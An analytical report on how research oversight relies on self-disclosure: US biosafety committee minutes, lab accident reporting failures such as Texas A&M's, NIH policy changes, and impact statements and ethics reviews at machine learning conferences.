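Institutional biosafety committees have overseen genetic engineering in American laboratories since 1976, decades before the first dual-use rules. Like those rules, they depend on researchers to disclose their work. But committees must keep minutes and make them available to the public, so outsiders can check more of their work than that of dual-use reviews. The minutes mostly concern accidents rather than misuse, but they provide a long record of what researchers and institutions reported and what was found only when others investigated.

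### How a committee learns of a project

A committee normally learns of an experiment from the scientist who wants to do it. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* explains that, under NIH's guidelines, the lead scientist makes the first risk assessment and proposes a containment level. The four biosafety levels range from BSL-1, for the least dangerous microbes, to BSL-4, for the most dangerous, such as Ebola virus. The committee then reviews the assessment, the laboratory's equipment, the staff's training and the plans for spills. It must have at least five members, including two local people with no other tie to the institution.

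NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*, the summary of a 2001 conference, says that a committee can ask for more information, require extra precautions or health checks for staff, and approve or refuse the work. Under the current guidelines, a committee needs NIH's permission to lower a project's containment level. Institutions that take federal money for research with engineered genetic material must send all such research to the committee, whoever pays for it. But *Innovation in biosafety oversight* notes that the guidelines are a condition of funding and do not have the force of a regulation.

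In *Guidance on the Content of Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, a memo from the NIH office in charge of the committees, Patterson (2007) wrote that minutes should give enough detail to explain each decision. The memo's list of matters to review includes the microbe's characteristics, the planned changes, the source of any inserted DNA and the containment, but not possible misuse. A committee could therefore approve an experiment like the Australian mousepox one and keep excellent minutes without asking whether the result might help an attacker.

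Researchers report their own work at two points. Before a project starts, they must recognise that the rules cover it and register it. If an accident or violation happens later, they must report it, and the institution must tell NIH about significant cases within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. An institution can handle one kind of reporting well and the other badly, so the evidence on each is best considered separately.

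### The request for minutes in 2004

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog in Texas, faxed nearly 400 institutions to ask for the minutes of their biosafety committees' last two meetings. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that about four-fifths of the universities replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies, but only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed a committee reviewing research. Hammond rated fewer than 5% of committees "adequate" on public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, but that rating measured openness, not safety.

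Many institutions replied that they had reviewed the research without holding a meeting. Tulane University's committee had worked by telephone and email until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said it had reviewed 222 projects in three and a half years, and had many approval letters as evidence. Rockefeller University said it had reviewed 161 projects but had only one set of minutes. The Medical College of Georgia had left projects out of its minutes to keep its researchers anonymous. NIH officials thought that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines.

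These replies are plausible. An approval letter is some evidence that somebody read the proposal, but an outsider can't learn from it whether anyone objected. A few of the records were also unreliable. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii later admitted writing two sets of minutes from memory for Hammond's benefit.

Elsewhere, work had gone ahead without any committee review. Hammond (2007) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* that the University of Georgia's committee had never reviewed experiments at a nearby federal laboratory that recreated major genes of the 1918 flu virus. Utah State University said its committee had approved at least 48 projects before the committee was organised.

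Hammond concluded that relatively few committees regularly met and reviewed research. His own survey doesn't fit that claim well, since most universities could show at least some review. He was also campaigning for fewer high-containment laboratories. But much of his evidence came from the institutions' own letters, and they had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

The most informative reply came from The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, later the Venter Institute. It typically had about 150 active projects, yet its committee had met only twice by July 2004, when Hammond complained to NIH. NIH asked whether the committee was reviewing research. The institute searched its projects and found nine that it had not properly registered or reviewed, including work with the genomes of the bacteria that cause plague and glanders. None of the nine involved large quantities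 of a pathogen. The institute said another 116 genetic engineering projects did not need review.

NIH confirmed by telephone that the committee had since reviewed the nine projects, and closed the case. Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that anyone at NIH had checked the other 116. The institute that had overlooked the nine had also decided that the rest were exempt, and someone could have tested that decision by going through a few dozen of them.

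### Matching minutes with grants

In 2006 Hammond ran a better test. He asked every registered committee for three years of minutes, picked 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above, and searched their minutes for each federal grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. The list of grants did not depend on what researchers had told the committee, so the search could in principle reveal work that nobody had registered.

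Of the 100 institutions, 32 had no such grants. Among the other 68, Hammond found every grant in the minutes at 2 institutions, at least half of the grants at 11, fewer than half at 28, and none at 27. He told Congress that he could verify full local oversight in only 2% of cases. The fairer figure is 2 out of 68, or 3%, because the other 32 had no grants to verify.

Even so, the lack of a match doesn't prove that a project went unreviewed. At 73% of the institutions, the minutes did not routinely name the microbes involved, so a committee could have approved a project without recording enough detail for Hammond to match it. A third of the committees reviewed only work with engineered DNA and would not have reviewed a study of an unmodified pathogen. Hammond also found projects in the minutes, including some on anthrax and plague, that matched no grant in his databases. His comparison is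 therefore stronger evidence that the minutes lacked the detail needed to check for reviews than that 27 institutions had reviewed none of their most dangerous work.

### What NIH did about it

NIH relied mostly on trust. It didn't collect minutes, and in about 30 years it had cut off funding only once, over a gene therapy study that a professor had moved abroad to avoid review. In 2005 it said it would soon begin site visits. A few years later it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, told Undark (*The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*, 2022) that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their work wasn't good enough, though he did not yet have tenure.

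Pressure to release minutes could also lead companies to withdraw their committees from NIH's register. In November 2006, Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to send minutes. By September 2007, eight companies had sent at least some, while 17 had withdrawn their committees without sending any. Companies without NIH funding had mostly registered by choice, so they could withdraw. Five of the 20 largest American biotechnology companies had a registered committee, and two of these released minutes. Both were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a local ordinance required them to follow the guidelines.

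Jessica Tucker, then a senior NIH official, told Undark in 2022 that the agency did not audit committees because this "isn't really our role as a funder". The agency dealt with problems as they arose. That works only if someone reports them, and an institution whose committee never meets is unlikely to do so.

### The infection at Texas A&M

Federal law was stricter than NIH's guidelines about accidents with select agents. It required laboratories to report any loss, release or occupational exposure immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. Texas A&M University failed to do this for a year.

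On February 9, 2006, a worker there cleaned a chamber that colleagues had used to spray *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and sometimes serious fever. She was an experienced tuberculosis researcher, but nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*. Her loose-fitting glasses were adequate for tuberculosis but probably let the bacteria reach her eyes. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later, before anyone knew about the exposure. She fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and a doctor first diagnosed flu. She then remembered the experiment, and a state laboratory confirmed the infection in April.

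The problem was now reporting the incidents rather than noticing them. In November 2006 government auditors visited the university and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. According to GAO, all the key officials who knew about the incidents were at the meeting, and none mentioned one. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the university told CDC in April 2007, after an inquiry from the Sunshine Project. According to the Dallas Morning News (2007), further documents obtained by the group showed that three other workers had tested positive in April 2006 for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

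CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work on April 20 and all its select-agent work on June 30, and then sent 18 investigators. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reports that they found three vials of a select agent missing, that CDC had never approved some of the experiments, and that people without clearance had access to dangerous agents on at least seven occasions. The infected worker was not authorised to work with *Brucella*. Inspectors had found none of this during their routine inspection in 2006. When members of Congress asked why, a GAO official replied that inspectors depend on documents and on people reporting honestly, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007).

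The university admitted it should have reported the *Brucella* infection sooner and later agreed to pay a $1 million fine, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. Its defense on Q fever was stronger. Officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses. The evidence of exposure was raised antibody levels, and one of the workers had recently come from a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present. CDC still believed the exposures had happened in Texas.

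The university then decided to stop reporting raised antibody levels unless the worker had symptoms. Only about half of people who catch Q fever become ill, so this rule would miss about half of infections even if everyone followed it. The CDC agreed that it needed to define "exposure" more clearly.

Other laboratories began to report more after the scandal. When Hammond asked Texas institutions for their records, two universities with long-standing programmes on tularemia and anthrax sent him accident reports, all written after the Texas A&M story broke. Both said they had no record of any earlier incident with such agents, even a minor one. They probably had earlier accidents that they did not record, though it is possible that they had none before April 2007.

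### Accidents found in the files

Hammond also found accidents by reading committee minutes. At the University of Texas at Austin in 2006, a centrifuge problem in a BSL-3 laboratory led staff to treat a researcher working with crosses between H5N1 bird flu and ordinary human flu. According to Hammond, the university did not tell the federal government. At the University of Iowa in 2005, researchers had engineered tularemia bacteria without the committee's approval, in experiments that included adding resistance to an antibiotic. In this case the committee eventually learned of the work.

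In a larger count, the Associated Press found more than 100 accidents and missing shipments since 2003 at American laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs and toxins (Insurance Journal, 2007). Some laboratories had failed to report accidents as the law required. Nobody had died, and regulators said the public had never been at risk. The count was rising, but so was the number of laboratories doing such work, so the rise doesn't show whether individual laboratories were becoming less safe.

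Collections like these make secretive institutions look safer. Hammond could find an accident only if the committee had recorded it in its minutes and the institution had released them, and he pointed out that his list was skewed towards more open institutions. A university with ten published accidents may therefore be safer than one with none.

The records remained hard to get. In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later none had sent minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. Biosafety officers gave reasons for caution, including harassment of scientists and the risk of revealing where dangerous microbes are kept.

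### How often committees say no

Nobody seems to have published how often committees refuse a project or change its containment level. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because committees can ask for changes first and vote once they have them. In July 2026, for example, Touro University's committee held back one protocol for two minor clarifications (*IBC meeting 7/21/26*, 2026).

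The three New York meetings that Undark observed suggest that a working committee does more than approve proposals. At one, members debated whether a study of a virus often used in gene therapy belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2. At Columbia University, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep them from mixing. However, the institutions had agreed to let a reporter watch, so they may not be typical.

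Committees also make mistakes about projects that researchers have disclosed. Hammond testified that in 2005 and 2006 researchers at the University of Wisconsin handled complete genetic copies of Ebola virus at BSL-3, although NIH's guidelines required BSL-4. The university's committee had approved the work and NIH had funded it, so better registration would not have prevented the mistake.

### Minutes online since June 2025

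In March 2025 NIH told institutions to post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held from June 1 onwards. It also began to publish the names of committee members. Since December 2025 each committee's registration has had to include a link to its minutes, according to *Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (2026), a memo from WCG, a company that manages committees for institutions. WCG had been posting its clients' minutes on its site, but NIH said each institution must use its own website.

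The rule has changed what some committees write down. In August 2025 the committee at the San Diego Biomedical Research Institute (2025) decided that its minutes would now include each project's title, a summary, the agent, the risk assessment and the biosafety level. NIH had asked for most of this in 2007. The previous minutes the committee had to approve were from December 2024.

Elsewhere the posted minutes reveal little. In June 2025 the committee at Nova Southeastern University (2025) renewed a study of an inhaled "anti-pathogen agent" by five votes to none. The only entry under "discussion" is that one member had not yet arrived. The vote doesn't show whether anyone examined the risks, or whether five other people would all have voted in favour.

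Compliance is also uneven. Touro University was still preparing its web page in July 2026, more than a year after the rule began. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette reports on its page that it has had no approved minutes since June 2025. The university may have little research to review, or its committee may be inactive, and an outsider can't tell which. The committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) concluded that it didn't have to post anything about projects outside NIH's guidelines, so work with unmodified pathogens could be missing even from a complete set of minutes.

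Posting also helps only if somebody reads the minutes. Boston University was already posting all of its committee's minutes online in early 2022, months before the preprint on its combined coronavirus surprised NIH. No published study seems to have used the new minutes yet. An obvious study would repeat Hammond's comparison with federal grants, which should work better now that more minutes name the microbe.

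### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH's draft biosafety policy would replace the guidelines and close the gap that Chattanooga identified. NIH says the policy would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves unmodified microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions. A senior official would have to assure NIH in writing that the institution complies, and NIH would have to approve the assurance every four years. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

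Committees would have to use one standard template for minutes and another for incidents. If all minutes had the same format, someone could finally count how often committees change or refuse a project.

The list of incidents that institutions must report to NIH would become more specific and, for low-risk work, shorter. According to a comparison by NIH, the list would include:

- any confirmed or possible infection acquired in a laboratory
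- any escape that could put the community at risk
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including a possible exposure
- BSL-2 incidents that require treatment specific to the microbe, beyond first aid
- any violation of the rules, such as working without the committee's approval

Institutions would handle lesser events themselves, such as an animal bite at BSL-2 or an accident that needs only first aid. The number of reports to NIH could therefore fall without any laboratory becoming safer. But the new wording would settle both Texas A&M disputes, because the *Brucella* accident happened at BSL-3 and it would be hard to argue that raised antibodies don't indicate at least a "potential" infection.

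Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports that do not go to NIH. People now have to request them under freedom of information law. Public posting could discourage reporting, because GAO noted in 2007 that institutions already had reason to fear bad publicity and the loss of grants. Several witnesses at that year's congressional hearing, including Texas A&M's interim president, wanted a no-fault system like the one in aviation. Hammond argued that openness leads to more reporting, citing the rise in reports after the Texas A&M story. But CDC had also just shut down a university's research, so fear of punishment explains the rise at least as well.

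The draft would let one or a few members approve some low-risk work, such as experiments with well-understood cell lines, on the committee's behalf. NIH does not allow this now. The change would give committees more time for dangerous projects, but it would also make the scientist's first description more important, since that description would determine whether the whole committee reads the proposal.

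### Work that nobody registered

Even perfect minutes cover only the projects that reached the committee. At the 2001 conference, Louis Kirchhoff, a professor at the University of Iowa, said this is a bigger problem for genetic engineering than for some other risky work, because scientists can usually start an experiment with engineered DNA without asking anyone. To obtain radioactive material or laboratory animals, they have to say what they plan to do with them. In a 2010 survey that Undark cites, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments were reviewed.

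Scientists also let old registrations lapse. Touro University's minutes of July 2026 mention researchers who had not updated their protocols despite several requests. The committee planned to email one of them again, mark the message as urgent and copy in the other members. It knew whom to contact because these researchers had registered before.

There is no national list of laboratories to compare with the committees' records. In 2007 GAO asked 12 federal agencies how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories the country had, and none of them knew. GAO has since called for a single body to assess the combined risks of such laboratories, including privately funded work. GAO reports that the government had not created one as of December 2025.

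Institutions can do some of this checking themselves. By 2001, all the oversight committees at Georgetown University's medical centre could search a shared database of research projects, and the centre's forms referred to one another. Other biosafety offices could compare their registrations with new grants, animal protocols and orders for synthetic DNA, and ask about any project that appears only on the other lists. This would find many unregistered projects, but it would probably miss an experiment like the one in Iowa if the scientists added it to an existing project and used materials already in their freezer.

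## Impact statements and ethics reviews at machine learning conferences

Most machine learning research never goes before anything like a biosafety committee. The first outsiders with any power over a project are often conference reviewers, because the field publishes most of its important papers at conferences instead of in journals. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest of these, began to require an impact statement describing the work's possible effects on society.

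The NeurIPS call for papers asked authors to include a statement on the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both good and bad, according to *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application.

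The organisers warned in the call for papers that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but they also told authors that they would not reject one solely because of its impact statement. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, more than 75% of the researchers who had submitted a paper believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them.

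A paper went to ethics reviewers only if one of its ordinary reviewers flagged it, so an author could describe a serious danger without anyone following up.

### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published that year. They classed 185 (10%) as opt-outs. Seventy-four statements were ambiguous, such as one that a method "brings risk" without specifying the risk. The opt-out rate was between 7% and 11%, depending on how these were classed.

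| Field | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Authors seem to have used the exemption mostly as the organisers intended. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they didn't have to.

The median statement, however, was only 138 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and other ethical questions. Ashurst and colleagues cite the survey's finding that most authors finished their statement within two hours, and almost half within one. About 16% of respondents had asked somebody outside their team for help.

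Authors also favoured positive language. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". A fifth of the statements contained no synonym of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude measure. The real imbalance may be larger, because an author could describe a benefit, such as helping doctors find tumours, without using any of the counted words.

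Some of the imbalance may come from confusion about the question. Funding agencies also ask for "broader impacts", and usually want researchers to describe benefits. Some NeurIPS authors considered only new harms that their own paper would introduce, and others considered only immediate effects, such as those in the next six months.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements closely. Authors raised bias in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. Some authors mentioned harms only briefly, and others left them out or said there were none. Bias and privacy were already familiar topics in the field by 2020, so the researchers who wrote the statements may, like the Swiss biologists, have been best at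 noticing risks that their colleagues already talked about.

Both studies cover only accepted papers. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, and most of the impact statements in the papers it did not accept are not public.

### Harms that belong to somebody else

In 2021 NeurIPS made the statement optional and asked authors to focus on negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found statements in 768 of the accepted papers and analysed a random sample of 231.

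Authors often attributed any harm to something other than their own work. In 33 statements (14%) they blamed a malicious user, and in 41 (18%) they warned about limitations or incorrect use of the method. One statement, about a method for processing video, reads "this approach can be utilized for a variety of purposes beyond our control". Other authors told practitioners to take care, without explaining how, or left the problem to future research.

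Some researchers attributed risks to their whole field rather than to their own paper. A paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that such methods can be unfair or invade privacy, but added that "our research is not expected to introduce new negative societal impact". This is probably true, and Rappert heard the same argument from biologists, who said that earlier papers had already made the dangerous result possible. If researchers can use this defence for every paper in a field, they never have to flag any of them, even when the field as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

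In 14 of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reviewer described the problem as one that affected a whole topic or field. One reviewer defended a paper that relied on ethically questionable image collections, arguing that a single team should not have to answer for them because other researchers used them too.

Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm they had named in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%), and in five (2%) they had taken a step themselves, such as making a method use less computing power. Researchers who prove a theoretical result may have no useful step to take, but many of these papers presented tools that people could use straight away.

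### How many papers reviewers flagged

In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers sent a flagged paper to ethics reviewers only if it had also received strong technical reviews. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes the organisers' account, reports that NeurIPS rejected four of these 13 papers because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on condition that the authors make changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021, but the organisers' account contradicts this.

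From 2021, every flagged paper was supposed to get an ethics review, even if it was technically weak. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures for that year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives a higher count for 2022 than the following year's report by NeurIPS (2023), which does not explain the difference.

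| Year | Main-track submissions | Flagged papers | Referral rate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 9,000 | 13 (only those with strong technical reviews) | About 0.1% | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | 4.0% or 3.5% | At least 103 false alarms |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% | None given |

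Ethics review at NeurIPS had fewer consequences in 2021 than in 2020, even after allowing for the change in which papers it covered. In 2020 the organisers rejected or attached conditions to 11 of 13 papers with strong technical reviews. In 2021 they accepted 16% of flagged papers, or about 42, and rejected one on ethical grounds. Of these roughly 43 papers that were otherwise good enough, nine (21%) faced rejection or conditions. The 2021 organisers wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", and reviewers may also have flagged milder problems. Chen and Lakkaraju, who co-chaired the ethics review in 2024, described it as advisory and said the ordinary programme committee made the final decision.

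Most flags concerned matters such as consent, copyright, bias and plagiarism rather than dangerous uses. In 2021 NeurIPS reviewers flagged 52 papers, or 0.6% of submissions, for inappropriate applications or impact, and the rate was the same in 2023. That is about 15 times the rate at which *Nature*'s publisher flagged biology papers, but the NeurIPS category was much broader and included human rights concerns.

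Reviewers at NAACL, a conference on language processing, flagged more. In 2021 they sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to the ethics committee, according to NAACL. The conference had given them ethics questions and asked them to state a reason for each flag. Language research also relies heavily on text that people wrote and on paid workers who label it, so there may have been more to flag. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that seven papers were accepted conditionally, and that for most of these the researchers had to clarify how they had treated human subjects.

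In their 2023 report, the NeurIPS organisers wrote that the ethics referral rate across all tracks had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77%. They interpreted this and similar trends as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rate would also have fallen if reviewers had become less attentive. The organisers also welcomed a drop in the number of papers flagged in the datasets and benchmarks track, from 112 the year before to 107. However, Luccioni and colleagues had counted only 81 in 2022. If their count is right, the number of flagged papers rose, though more slowly than the number of submissions.

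### Two committees, three papers in common

Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by a single reviewer, and only eight papers were flagged by more than one.

That year NeurIPS also ran an experiment in which 882 papers each went to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three papers on both lists. Because neither set could copy from the other, these lists are a much better basis for a two-list estimate than anything available in biology. If every flag was correct, the overlap implies that about 169 of the 882 papers (19%) had an ethical problem and that each set of committees caught about 13% of them.

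Many flags were wrong. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented, and others because they suspected plagiarism, which was a matter for the programme chairs. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. If we remove 35% of each list and assume the three shared papers had real problems, about 15 papers remain on one list and 14 on the other. The estimate then falls to 70 papers (8%), and the catch rate rises to about 21%.

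Neither estimate is precise, because the overlap is only three papers. The first estimate, 169, would have been 127 with four shared papers and 253 with two. But the small overlap makes it unlikely that reviewers caught most of what another committee would have flagged.

Late in the 2021 review, the organisers searched submissions for the names of datasets that their makers had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged, though Bengio and colleagues don't say how many. They recommended that future organisers run such searches early and systematically. In 2022 the organisers again relied on a keyword search to find overlooked papers.

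False alarms were a problem in 2022 as well. Reviewers flagged more than 112 main-track papers without explanation, so ethics reviewers had to guess what the concern was. In the datasets track, ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of the 81 flagged papers. They considered 25 of these problems serious, and another four severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. ACL Rolling Review is a reviewing service that several language conferences share. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* now require reviewers to justify every flag and warn that too many flags can delay valuable research.

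### Whether the authors had named the same harm

The 2021 ethics reviews give a rough idea of how often authors had already acknowledged the ethical issue in their paper. Reviewers could tick a box if they thought the authors had not. For 82% of the 202 papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer ticked this box. In 43% of those cases, the other reviewer thought the authors had acknowledged the issue adequately.

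Both reviewers were satisfied with at most 18% of the flagged papers, and they disagreed about another 35%. For the remaining 47%, neither reviewer gave the authors credit for adequately acknowledging the harm. The share of flagged papers whose authors had adequately acknowledged it was therefore between zero and about half, depending on which reviewer one believes and what an unticked box meant.

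Even this range is doubtful, because some reviewers seem to have misused the box. Both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of these papers, so at most 65% could have had an unacknowledged one. But at least one reviewer ticked the box for an unacknowledged issue in 82% of them. In at least 17% of the papers, then, a reviewer ticked the box even though neither reviewer had found an issue.

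Similarly, in 49 of the 96 public ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read (51%), the ethics reviewer asked the authors to identify an issue or discuss it further. These reviews cover only 50 papers, because the reviews of another 215 rejected papers are not public. The sample may also overstate how often authors overlooked issues or discussed them too little, because a reviewer who had read a thorough discussion of a harm might see no need to flag the paper for ethics review.

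The examples suggest that authors and ethics reviewers differed in what they looked for. Authors repeatedly named the same few misuses by bad actors, such as fake videos, fake news and surveillance. Ethics reviewers raised these too, but also considered ordinary users. One pointed out that an image generator could promote "racially-biased standards of beauty". Another noted that a method for identifying people from a few of their decisions would interest marketers and the police.

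Reviewers also caught simple mistakes. One reviewer found that a paper had used Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that its creators had withdrawn. The authors said they had used it only because an earlier paper had, and they agreed to replace it.

Ethics reviewers were an imperfect standard. Two of them agreed on whether a paper had an ethical issue about 74% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.49, higher than the 0.286 for the three English research ethics committees, but the NeurIPS reviewers may have been able to read each other's comments, which could have raised their agreement.

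### From a statement to a checklist

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 replaced the required statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors no longer needed a separate section, but any discussion counted towards the page limit, which was raised by one page to make room for this and other new requirements. NeurIPS (2021) also published ethics guidelines covering, for instance, whether a paper's data contained personal information or encoded bias.

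Most authors then stopped writing about social impact. About 90% had written something in 2020, but Liu and colleagues found a statement in only 32.9% of accepted papers in 2021. Their software searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and may have missed some discussions. They read a random 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found nothing relevant. With so small a sample, the software could plausibly have missed discussions in up to 22% of those papers, which would raise the share with a statement to nearly half. Even then, many authors wrote about impact in 2020 because the conference required it.

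The checklist also made ethics reviewers' work harder. Authors were meant to point to the relevant part of their paper, but Bengio and colleagues report that these pointers were not enough, and that reviewers often had to read the whole paper to judge whether the authors had thought about the issue.

NeurIPS still uses a checklist. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), a paper on how developers train language models, reproduces the current form. The conference rejects any paper without the checklist before review, but it generally does not reject one for an answer of "no" or "not applicable". Authors must justify their answers in a sentence or two.

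A "yes" also doesn't always mean that a paper discusses a harm. The current question at NeurIPS is whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical study of the method behind many image generators, answered "yes" and explained that it included an impact statement, but that the work was mostly theoretical and raised no concerns. That may well be correct, but anyone who used "yes" answers to count the papers that discussed a harm would include this one.

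### ICML's ready-made sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required papers to include an impact statement since 2024, but it provides standard wording for authors who see nothing unusual to discuss. They may write that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many potential consequences for society needs special mention.

ICML expects more from some authors. In its *Publication Ethics*, it tells them to make "a reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, but it makes some allowance for risks that arise when others apply a general-purpose method. ICML's 2026 rules add that authors who use copyrighted training material should address this in the impact statement.

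The stock sentence lets any ICML author meet the impact statement requirement without naming a harm. Its wording is nearly always the same, so someone could easily count how many papers use it, and how many of those a second reader would have flagged. Nobody seems to have published either number.

The closest available figures come from EMNLP, another language-processing conference. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Aberdeen NLP Research Group, 2026) examined 73,922 checklist answers from the 2025 conference and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impact of their work. In 6% of checklists, the answer to a follow-up question contradicted the answer to the main one, which suggests that some authors did not read the form carefully.

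The group considers the dismissals evidence of surface compliance. This seems too harsh, since some papers on language processing, such as one proposing a better way to split sentences into words, pose no particular risk. But 53% is far above the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020, when language researchers wrote longer statements than average. The format probably explains some of the gap, because dismissing a risk takes much less effort on a form than in a written paragraph, but it can't explain all of it, because the two conferences also have different authors and asked different questions.

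More guidance does not necessarily improve ethics statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers who use AI to generate or analyse music often used these statements ineffectively. The paper suggested harms that others could discuss, but raised the concern that people would treat the suggestions as boxes to tick and produce yet more formulaic statements.

Stricter enforcement is possible. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 rules of six computer security conferences, all of which can reject a paper for not complying with their ethics requirements. Three require authors to weigh benefits against harms. But in their comparison, only two ask about misuse, and only under certain conditions or as encouragement. This gap is surprising because security researchers routinely publish ways to break into computers.

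Language models could make checking less work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an assistant that read authors' checklist answers for NeurIPS 2024 and suggested improvements. The researchers showed its comments only to the authors, to avoid biasing the review, so it could help careful authors write better answers but didn't give the conference an independent check. For that, the organisers would have to run a model on whole papers without showing it the authors' answers, then have people check a sample of the papers it flagged and those it cleared.

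### What papers were later used for

Another way to test authors' predictions is to see who later uses their work. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference to more than 23,000 later patents that built on them. Of the papers and patents that its researchers annotated by hand, 90% made it possible to extract data about people, and only 1% dealt solely with things other than humans.

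These figures need some caution because extracting data about people is a much broader category than surveillance, and presumably includes software that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian. A patent also describes what somebody hoped to do with an idea, which may never have become a product. The collection also omits papers that led to no patents, so the typical vision paper may be less closely tied to such uses.

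Still, computer vision is too closely linked to watching people for vision researchers to call surveillance unforeseeable. Many of them do foresee it, and it was one of the harms that authors named most often in 2021. But they tended to describe it as the work of "malicious" or "nefarious" people, while most patent filers are companies and institutions acting openly. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider harm from well-intentioned users, and the patents are a good reason to do so.

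The patent study did not compare the later uses with what authors had predicted. That comparison is now possible for the 2020 NeurIPS statements, because six years have passed and all 1,898 are in a public dataset. Researchers could find the 2020 papers that surveillance patents cite and count how many of their impact statements mentioned surveillance. The word appeared 79 times across all the statements, so at most 4% of them used it. Only 96 of the papers had computer vision as their main application area, so that share may not be as low as it seems.

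### Reflection, and papers with nothing to declare

Defenders of impact statements can argue that this counting measures the wrong thing, because the aim was to make researchers think. Some authors in the 2020 survey said that the thinking was the most valuable part. On this view, an author who considers the question honestly and concludes that there is nothing to report has done what the conference asked.

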